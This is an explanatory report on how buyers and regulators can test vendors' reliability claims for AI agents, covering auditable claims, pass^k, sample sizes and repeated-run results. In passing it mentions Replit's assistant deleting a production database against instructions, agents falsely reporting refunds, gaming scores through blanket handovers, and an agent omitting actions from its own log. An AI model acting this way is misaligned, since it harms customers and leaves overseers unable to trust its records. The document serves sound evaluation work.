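# Checking vendors' claims that an AI agent is reliable

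## What a reliability claim says, and what would check it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing a database, over several steps. Like a chatbot that only writes replies, an agent can misinform a customer, but it can also refund the wrong order. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, banking operations and much else. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, says its agent Fin resolves 2 million conversations a week. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe each week merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans. Sellers describe their agents as accurate, safe to leave unattended or certified, and a buyer or regulator has to work out what evidence would confirm such a description.

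Customers buy a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and retries. The same model can score differently in another scaffold. The customer then adds its own data, permissions and human checks. A deployment is this whole system as one customer runs it. Hsu and colleagues attach reliability claims to the deployment because the risk arises there. For example, an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses different risks from the same product with live credentials.

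A sales demonstration shows the seller's deployment on tasks the seller picked, usually run once each. An agent that fails one task in ten at random will still complete a five-task demonstration without a fault 59% of the time. Pilots can also leave the failure rate unmeasured. Parloa, itself a vendor, sketches such a pilot in *What are AI hallucinations in customer service?* (2026). The agent passed every test scenario and won over the steering committee, but nobody had a figure when the legal department asked how often it would tell a customer something false.

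### Capability and reliability

Reliability is whether an agent does a task dependably, as distinct from capability, which is whether it can do the task at all. A reliable agent does the task the same way each time, still does it when conditions change slightly, gives warning when it may fail, and causes limited harm when it does fail.

Suppose two agents each get 90% of refund requests right. One fails on every request in a foreign currency, and the other fails at random. A manager can send the foreign-currency cases to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but someone has to check everything the second agent does. Average accuracy doesn't capture this difference, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately, along four dimensions that draw on aviation, nuclear power and car safety.

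Consistency means that repeating a task under the same conditions gives the same result. A customer who asks on Monday and again on Tuesday whether an opened box can be returned should get the same answer both times.

Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change slightly. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Salesforce had this problem with its own support agent. When customers mentioned trouble with their "live chat", a Salesforce product, the agent treated the words as a demand for a human engineer.

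A predictable agent gives warning when it is likely to be wrong. If it states 80% confidence on a batch of warranty questions, about 80% of those answers should be right. This match between stated confidence and results is called calibration, and it lets a business send the low-confidence cases to staff.

The fourth dimension is bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, in a deliberately narrow sense of the word. An agent that sorts a customer list wrongly does little harm, but Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues leave this dimension out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score well on average.

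Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion essay, that an agent doing high-stakes work unattended would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. The threshold is their judgement, and they offer no measurement to support it. It also applies only to automation. When a person reviews the output, a wrong suggestion is an annoyance, so how much reliability a buyer needs depends a good deal on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect.

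### What vendors claim

Customer-service vendors publish plenty of numbers, and their websites show six common sorts of claim.

The simplest reliability claim is an accuracy figure. Fini, a startup that sells support agents, headlines its *Trust Metrics* page with "a 90% resolution rate at 99% accuracy". It names human review as its method, but doesn't state how many conversations were reviewed, which version of the agent was used, what period the figures cover or what counts as an error. It defines the 99% metric as the share of AI chats in which the customer's problem was solved. Its definition of the 90% resolution rate is nearly the same, so the two figures presumably have different denominators. Fini lists the same accuracy metric at 95% in a summary of its website dated 24 September 2026, and its co-founder Singla (2026) gives 98% in *Which Support AI Actually Prevents Hallucinations?*.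 Mehta (2025), in *99.8% Accuracy*, credits a competitor, Crescendo.ai, with 99.8% "response accuracy", which seems to be a different measure. If that is a rate per reply, and errors are independent, about 98% of ten-reply conversations would be free of errors.

Vendors also advertise the share of cases their agents resolve. Intercom claims an average of 76% for Fin across more than 12,000 customers. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's billing guide, the company counts a case as resolved if the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A customer who gives up in frustration therefore counts as a resolution, for which Intercom charges $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Intercom deducts the case if the customer returns to the same conversation. Fini counts only problems solved end to end with no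 human handover as resolved, so its 90% can't be compared with Intercom's 76%. Maven AGI promises "up to 93% autonomous resolution", which would be true if a single client reached that rate.

Some vendors claim that their agents never hallucinate, meaning that the agents never present a falsehood as fact. Singla reports 98% accuracy "with zero hallucinations" over more than 2 million queries. If both figures cover all the queries, about 40,000 answers were inaccurate but none was a hallucination, so the claim depends on how Fini defines a hallucination. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* shows the figure 99.9% above a caption about Fin's "industry-low hallucination rate", presumably meaning the share of answers free of hallucination. Lorikeet, by contrast, writes in *Best AI Support Platforms for Hallucination Prevention and Accuracy (2026)* that no support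 platform is immune, though it ranks itself first for regulated support.

Claims of autonomy are vaguer. Fini promises that its agent will "be fully autonomous in 30 days". Intercom says Fin "can resolve every customer issue, no matter how complex" on the same page as the 76% average, and the two claims cannot both be true as written. A buyer can't tell from either company's phrase which actions the agent takes alone, or who steps in when it cannot continue.

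Vendors' rankings tend to conflict. Intercom says Fin "wins every head-to-head test" on resolution rate, citing tests by its own customers. Fini publishes a chart that gives itself 80% and Fin 60%, based on an analysis of over 3,000 support tickets, but does not name the quantity on the axis. Both claims could be true if they refer to different tests.

The last kind of claim is certification. Intercom lists SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001, ISO 27701, AIUC-1 and HIPAA (a US health-privacy law). Several of these concern the company more than the product. ISO 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and Hsu and colleagues point out that it does not certify the behaviour of any particular agent.

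Vendors word their claims more precisely when their own money is at risk. Fini offers customers with over a million tickets a year a refund if its agent resolves fewer than 90% of eligible queries in the first 90 days, provided the agent handles at least 100,000 interactions in that time. According to Fini's summary, the other grounds for a refund are customer satisfaction and response time, not the 99% accuracy figure. Intercom promises $1 million to high-volume customers in a special programme who fail to reach a 65% resolution rate, eleven points below the average it advertises. These terms are much closer to something a buyer could test because both set a threshold, and Fini's also set a minimum volume and a period.

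### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt a habit of professional auditors, who ask before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. On this definition a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent is meant to follow, and its version
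- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule

All four have to be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a reliability claim. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope, and all of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

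Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The narrower, auditable version requires that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 was covered by a permission. The permission must name the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand. This version does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows one approval to cover a batch. Three logs are relevant to the claim, one written by the agent, one by the server that issues permissions, and one by the gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

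The three logs agree on one email, and it meets the policy. For a second email, the agent's chat window recorded a user clicking to confirm, but the permission server's log, which is complete for the period, shows no permission covering it. That one exception contradicts the claim for the whole month. A third email was sent during an hour for which the firm lost the server's log, so we can't tell whether it met the policy. A permission may have existed even though the surviving records don't show one. Finally, the gateway's log shows four emails, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent's log has valid digital signatures, but they don't reveal the missing entry because a signature protects only entries that were written.

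Contradicting a claim is thus much easier than supporting it. Zhao and colleagues prove why under a simple model. Two versions of March could be identical except that in the second, the agent sent an extra, unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log would be the same in both, so a rule that uses only that log must return the same verdict for both and can never return "supported" without risking error. Supporting a claim therefore requires a record that the audited party does not write. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

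A buyer can ask who writes each record and whether an outsider can get it. The record behind Fini's 99% is the reviewers' grades, and the company does not name the reviewers or say how a buyer could get their work.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on a real agent, and they did not address sampling. Their verdict rule also suits claims of the form "every action conforms", which a single exception disproves. A claimed rate of 99% allows for exceptions, so it needs a different rule.

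### The operating boundary

A reliability claim also needs to specify which system it covers and where it is meant to hold, because a policy and a set of logs don't establish either. Hsu and colleagues, writing for banks and their supervisors, define an operating boundary for this purpose, made up of the stated autonomy, domain, permitted actions and controls within which the claim is meant to hold. Autonomy ranges from only making suggestions to acting without approval at the time. The domain covers the use case, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction. The boundary also includes explicit lists of permitted and prohibited actions. The controls are measures that contain the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and rollback.

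One example is a coding agent inside a bank. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them for review, but it may not merge or deploy changes or touch access controls. A person approves every merge, and the system logs everything the agent does. The reliability claim lasts one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially, whichever comes first. It doesn't cover use on customer-facing systems, which needs a new assessment.

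Each part of the claim can be tested. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain, and the controls claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. Even the claim that "a person approves every action" can be partly checked with evidence. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted as a test. If reviewers approve by reflex, the deployment counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

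Their paper is a working draft and lists as an open question whether different reviewers would classify the same agent the same way. The boundary is still useful to a buyer, if only because a seller who cannot specify it has not yet made a definite claim.

### Rewriting "99% accurate"

Suppose a seller tells an online retailer that "our support agent is 99% accurate". They could write down the following before the agent goes live. The details are invented.

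| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release 4.2 of the agent on one named model version, with the retailer's tools, help articles and settings as of 4 January 2027 |
| Operating boundary | English web chat about orders, returns and delivery. The agent may look up orders, explain policy and refund up to $50. It may not refund more or change account details. It hands over to staff whenever a customer asks |
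| Task population and period | Every conversation from 4 to 31 January 2027 in which the agent answered a question or took an action, including those that ended in a handover or with the customer leaving |
| Definition of an error | A conversation containing any statement that conflicts with the retailer's policy that day, any wrong or prohibited action, any report of an action that never happened, or any missed handover |
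| Records and writers | Transcripts (the retailer's chat platform), refunds (the payment processor), order changes (the order system), grades (two reviewers the retailer employs) |
| Decision rule | The reviewers grade 2,000 conversations that the retailer draws at random. With 11 errors or fewer the claim is supported, with 30 or more it is contradicted. With 12 to 29, or with enough missing records to change the result, it is undecidable |

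Buyer and seller will mostly argue over which conversations to count and what counts as an error. Excluding abandoned chats may exclude the agent's worst conversations. Because a proper handover counts as correct here, an agent could score well by handing over everything difficult, so the retailer should ask for the handover rate alongside the error rate. Checking refunds requires the payment processor's record, because a transcript in which the agent writes "I have refunded you" looks the same whether or not the money moved.

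The rule's middle band is wide because of sampling error. Twenty errors in 2,000 is an error rate of exactly 1%, but chance could easily produce that count from a true rate somewhat above or below 1%. The 95% confidence interval falls entirely below 1% at 11 or fewer errors and entirely above it at 30 or more.

The worst outcomes call for a floor rather than a rate. Hsu and colleagues use floors for these outcomes, meaning conditions the agent must pass whatever its average. The retailer could add a floor that no refund above $50 is issued without a person's approval. The verdict rule from Zhao and colleagues applies to this claim unchanged. If the log of approvals is complete, one unapproved $400 refund in the payment processor's record contradicts the claim, even if the other 1,999 conversations in the sample were faultless. If the seller switches to a new model on 15 January, the claim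 covers only the conversations before that date, and the retailer has to draw a new sample for later ones.

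## Pass@k, pass^k and how many trials a claim needs

A retailer that grades 2,000 different conversations once each learns how often its agent fails, but not how consistently it succeeds at the same task. Measuring consistency requires running each task repeatedly and counting the successes. Two metrics summarise the counts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass power k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

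Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8 on a set of retail tasks. The 25% is actually pass^8, because an agent's pass@8 can't be lower than its pass@1.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose a tester runs one task n times and c of the runs succeed. Now imagine picking k of those n runs at random. There are C(n,k) possible picks, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. Hence:

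- pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The tester calculates each metric for every task, then averages across tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave this estimator for pass@k, and newer agent benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) report both metrics this way.

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k = 3, there are ten ways to pick three of the runs. Four of these sets contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.40. All ten include at least one success because only one run failed, so pass@3 is 1.

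Many people skip the counting and raise the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8³, or 0.51. This shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because the observed rate varies from test to test and cubing exaggerates a lucky count more than it reduces an unlucky one. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 80% of the time on this task, so its true pass^3 is 0.51. In five runs, it will succeed five times in about a third of all tests, four times in 41% and three times in 20%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the counting formula gives the correct 0.51, while the shortcut gives 0.58. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, the shortcut gives 0.20 on average, when the right answer is 0.125. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives an answer that is too low on average.

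The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the shortcut as the definition of pass^k. Its example is a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time, which gives a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats both the formula and the example. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) attributes figures of 97% and about 34% to "empirical testing", although both can be calculated, without any testing, for any agent with a 70% success rate on every task. A buyer who sees a pass^k figure should ask how many times the vendor ran each task.

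A worse mistake is to let n count unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code, instead of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates this with two invented agents that each submit one program and pass 40% of its unit tests. The agent with ten tests gets a pass@5 of 0.98 and the agent with five gets 1.0, although neither has produced a working program.

### Two agents that both score 80%

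Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@8 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Average raised to the power 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Raising the average to the power 8 gives the right pass^8 for the first agent but a figure far too low for the second, which gets the same result every time it repeats a task. For both agents, 0.17 is the chance of completing the tasks of eight different customers in a row, when each task is chosen at random. Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, so a vendor who describes it as a run of satisfied customers has confused the two.

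Besides differences between tasks, shared conditions can make runs succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent handles every return correctly when the retailer's order system is up and fails whenever it is down, which happens on one day in five. A tester who makes all eight runs on one day has an 80% chance of seeing eight successes. With one run on each of eight separate days, that chance drops to 17%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition that affects success, pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power k, and pass@k is lower than the corresponding formula for independent attempts predicts.

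A gap between the measured pass^k and the average success rate raised to the power k is an easy-to-compute sign that the runs aren't independent. The gap isn't good news in itself, because an agent whose failures share a cause will go long stretches without failing and then fail many customers at once. A short test can easily fall within one of those stretches.

### τ-bench, where pass^k comes from

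Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, proposed pass^k for such agents in *τ-bench* (2024). In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer, such as someone who wants to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair, following a script the agent can't see. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written policy and changes a database through tools. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

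In the first results, now dated, GPT-4o was the best model tested. Its pass@1 was 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline, and its retail pass^8 was just under 25%. That drop in retail is partly due to erratic behaviour, though people often cite it as proof of that alone. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61.2% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so much of its failure must have been concentrated in tasks it usually or always got wrong. Yao and colleagues set the agent to its least random setting and let the simulated customer's wording vary from run to run, so their pass^8 mixes consistency with robustness to phrasing.

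Researchers still use τ-bench in 2026, but seldom in its original form. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts it to Southeast Asian languages, takes retail and airline tasks from a corrected release, because some of the originals contained errors, and telecom tasks from a successor, τ²-bench. A third version, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice calls. *CAST* (2026) also tests on τ-trait, an extension that has 218 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and telehealth and simulates customers with different personalities. A "τ-bench score" reported without a version and a domain could refer to any of these.

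### Which metric fits which use

Pass@k makes sense when a quick, trustworthy check can pick out the good attempt. Programming is the standard case, because unit tests can reject bad code before anyone relies on it. Chen and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's early Codex model on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with a single attempt per problem, and 77.5% when unit tests chose among 100 attempts. When the choice among the 100 was based only on the probability the model assigned to each attempt, it solved 44.5%. A vendor that quotes pass@100 for a job without such tests is quoting the equivalent of the 77.5%, but the customer gets something nearer the 44.5%.

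Pass^k fits work in which every run takes effect. A customer-service agent, for example, has only one chance to handle each customer's refund correctly. Pass^k fits unattended jobs that repeat, such as a nightly reconciliation of payments, even better because the same task recurs. Neither consistency nor pass^k matters much for brainstorming. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a tool that offers the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful.

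Some products fall in between because their scaffold makes several attempts in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system), tests each one and releases only the attempt that passes. The buyer should treat the whole procedure as a single attempt and measure the pass^k of what it releases. This also counts the cases where a bad attempt passes the test.

### Objections to pass^k

Any k is mathematically valid, but the choice greatly affects the result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.73, a pass^8 of 0.43 and a pass^20 of 0.12. Yao and colleagues went up to k = 8, while Khanal and colleagues and *SEATauBench* used k = 3. A seller can choose a small k to make its own agent look dependable or a large one to make a rival's look hopeless. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks the agent never fails. The best defence is to ask for the whole curve of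 pass^k against k. If that isn't available, the buyer can choose a k that matches the intended use. For example, if staff check a nightly job once a week, the relevant figure is pass^7, because seven runs happen between checks.

Pass^k also mixes how capable an agent is with how consistent it is. *SEATauBench* separates them by dividing pass^3 by pass@1, which gives 0.64 for the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task and 1 for the agent that gets the same result every time it tries a given task. Rabanser and colleagues don't use k. They compute (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and average over tasks, which gives 0.36 and 1 for the same two agents. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, so this score means little without pass@1.

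The estimate is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example in which eight successes in ten runs produce a pass^8 estimate of 2.2%. Nine successes would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 17%, and only nine successes in ten runs would give an estimate near that. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but a tester measuring a single task needs far more runs than k.

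For safety, the most important objection to pass^k is that it scores only the outcome and treats all failures alike. A needless handover and a refund to the wrong person each count as one failure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also pass after processing a return without the confirmation their policy requires. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome scores miss changes in how an agent reached its result, and also compare the sequences of actions. Those sequences matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct what an agent did, but mostly not to a customer who only wants the right refund.

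### What a clean record proves

An agent that completes n independent trials without a failure might still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate that statisticians call the rule of three.

A perfect score on 26 tasks therefore still allows a failure rate of about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the ones that remained after a check for errors. That is enough to compare models on several measures, as they did, but even a perfect score would be weak support for a claimed success rate of 95%.

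| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

The last three rows span the threshold that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest for unattended high-stakes work.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, a seller needs a product much better than the claim, or a test large enough to allow a few failures.

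Writing 3,000 different tasks and establishing the right answer to each is expensive, and probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run with open-weight models, so 3,000 runs would cost about $15. Yao and colleagues' retail runs cost about $0.61 each in 2024, including the simulated customer, or roughly $1,800 for 3,000.

### Why reruns do not replace new tasks

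New tasks are expensive, so testers are tempted to rerun old ones. A vendor with 50 tasks can run each eight times and advertise 400 trials. But if the tasks differ in difficulty, running a task a second time adds little information to the first run.

The intraclass correlation (ρ) is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. A rerun is as informative as a new task when ρ = 0 and adds no information when ρ = 1. To estimate how many independent trials the runs are worth, the tester divides the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does this for repeated coding trials. With eight runs of each of 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 5.2, so the 400 runs are worth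 about 77 independent trials. However many times the tester reran those 50 tasks, the total would never be worth more than about 83.

If the agent succeeds in 80% of the 400 runs, the margin of error with 77 effective trials is about 9 percentage points either way. Treating the runs as independent would give about 4. If all 400 runs succeed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of nearly 4% with 77 effective trials, compared with 0.75% with 400 independent ones. But the tester can't estimate ρ from runs with no failures, so a cautious buyer would count only the 50 tasks, which gives a bound of about 6%.

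A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests looking up and combining facts. They also show that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many different tasks as possible. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each. Oddly, the paper also gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent.

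Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, warns against that kind of pooling in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one of the paper's examples, task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Tasks can also overlap. On one reading test, in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Fifty support tasks written from the same three help articles would have a similar problem.

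The same arithmetic applies to the language models that some vendors use to grade transcripts. Having a model grade the same transcript ten times may add little information over grading it once. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one test set, ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

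Reruns are still necessary for measuring pass^k and for telling an agent that fails erratically from one that consistently fails the same tasks. They also make comparisons between products more reliable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates that a dependable comparison on its three tasks needs about six runs of each configuration.

If the test covers the buyer's entire workload, such as 26 fixed monthly reports, there are no other tasks to generalise to, so each rerun counts in full as evidence. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), an engineering design test with 26 tasks, calculates one margin of error that reflects only reruns of the same tasks and a wider one that also allows for a different draw of tasks. A vendor who wants a small margin will prefer the narrower one, but it is legitimate only for a claim about the tasks tested.

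### Errors that add up over steps

A single attempt at a task is a chain of steps. If all T steps have to be right and each goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 50-step task 61% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right. An accuracy figure therefore means very different things depending on whether it is measured per action, per reply or per task.

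The formula is a rough guide, because agents can notice mistakes and try again. If each step goes wrong 5% of the time, the formula predicts success in 36% of 20-step tasks. If the agent catches four out of five errors and repeats the step, the success rate rises to 81%. Much therefore depends on whether the agent can catch and correct its errors. It can retry a failed database search, but usually can't take back an email.

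Khanal and colleagues tested the formula on 396 tasks with ten open-weight models, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and concluded that success falls faster than the formula predicts, but their full results are more mixed. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium-length tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 85% of the long tasks against a predicted 74%. Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted on long tasks. It succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% on the long ones if they have four times as many steps, but it succeeded on 22%.

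They attribute the shortfalls to persistence, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the formula a single error makes the task fail and later errors make no difference. Success falls faster than the formula predicts only if the risk of a first error is higher in longer tasks. Their data suggest it sometimes is. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, ended 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest ones before completing the first subtask.

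Human working time also doesn't reliably indicate how many steps an agent will need. In the same experiment, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of that length took 15 to 25.

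A better model would include retries and dead ends. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds one from an agent's logs by estimating how often the agent moves from each kind of step to the next, to success or to failure. It also checks whether the model fits the logs, but the method has so far been tested only on controlled data, not on real τ-bench logs. For now, a buyer whose tasks run to 50 steps can estimate reliability better by running a few hundred complete tasks than by multiplying out a per-step accuracy.

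## What repeated-run experiments show about current agents

Few buyers will pay for thousands of trials, so published experiments that repeat tasks are a useful place to start. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which range from simple lookups to long chains of web searches and calculations, and the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench.

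Under the published protocol, each model attempted every task five times in identical conditions. The researchers then introduced one kind of disturbance at a time. They had GPT-4o reword every task five ways, in the style of a hurried customer who makes typos and leaves out words. They made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. They changed data formats, for example by turning a departure time of "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

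The scores appear on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows two models' scores, averaged over both benchmarks, and the range across all 15 models. A higher score is always better.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | Range, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
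| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Same use of resources | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
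| Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.87 |

### Consistency

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, while a task with no successes scores 1. Claude 3 Haiku fails most tasks every time, so it scores higher than GPT-5.5 on this measure despite having less than a quarter of its accuracy.

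GPT-5.5's score of 0.71 implies that between 30% and 45% of tasks succeeded in some of the five runs and failed in others, although the instructions never changed. The estimate is a range because a four-to-one split lowers a task's score by 0.64, while a three-to-two split lowers it by 0.96. Even the best score, 0.87, implies mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks.

The small number of runs also inflates these scores, because a few runs will often agree by luck. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task should score 0.36, but its expected score is 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. Some of the published scores seem to be based on three runs. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 on the 26 τ-bench tasks. Three runs of each task would produce both numbers if 16 of the 78 attempts succeeded and seven tasks had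 mixed results, while five complete runs of each task can't produce either.

The preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave every task a score of zero unless all its runs had the same result. Princeton University has since corrected the formula, so consistency scores quoted from the preprint are too low to compare with current ones.

Other scores compare the actions the agent took in each run. One compares the mix of actions, such as how often the agent searched or opened a file. Another compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. All 15 models score higher on mix than on order, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but vary when they take them. Part of that gap comes from the formulas, because two runs with different mixes of actions must also differ in sequence, and the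 order score for any pair of runs can't exceed the mix score.

Resource consistency measures how much costs, running times and numbers of calls vary across repeated runs of the same task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, which corresponds to a typical variation of about a third around the average. This matters to a buyer who pays by usage.

Raj and colleagues measured consistency differently and got similar results. They tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-mini and the OpenHands scaffold running Kimi K2 on 500 software repairs, 64 data-transformation tasks and 500 function-calling tasks, with three trials per prompt. They compared pairs of runs from the original prompt and altered versions of it, and scored consistency as the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded or both failed. The score was about 0.75 to 0.90 when only the wording changed.

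Those numbers look better than the tracker's, but their scale gives higher scores for the same behavior. If an agent succeeds at random 80% of the time, two runs have the same outcome in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and a coin toss would score 50%. Doubling the agreement and subtracting 1 converts it to the (2p − 1)² scale, where the range is roughly 0.5 to 0.8, much like the tracker's.

Raj and colleagues also built a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis of perfect agreement. They subtract 1 from the average agreement, multiply by the square root of the number of tasks and divide by the standard deviation across tasks. A result far below zero counts as significant inconsistency. But perfect agreement leaves no room for chance, so a single disagreement refutes it. Suppose an agent agrees with itself completely on 490 of 500 tasks and half the time on the other ten. It scores about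 −3.2 and fails the test, though most buyers would be very happy with its consistency. A finding of "statistically significant inconsistency" therefore gives almost no information about how inconsistent an agent is.

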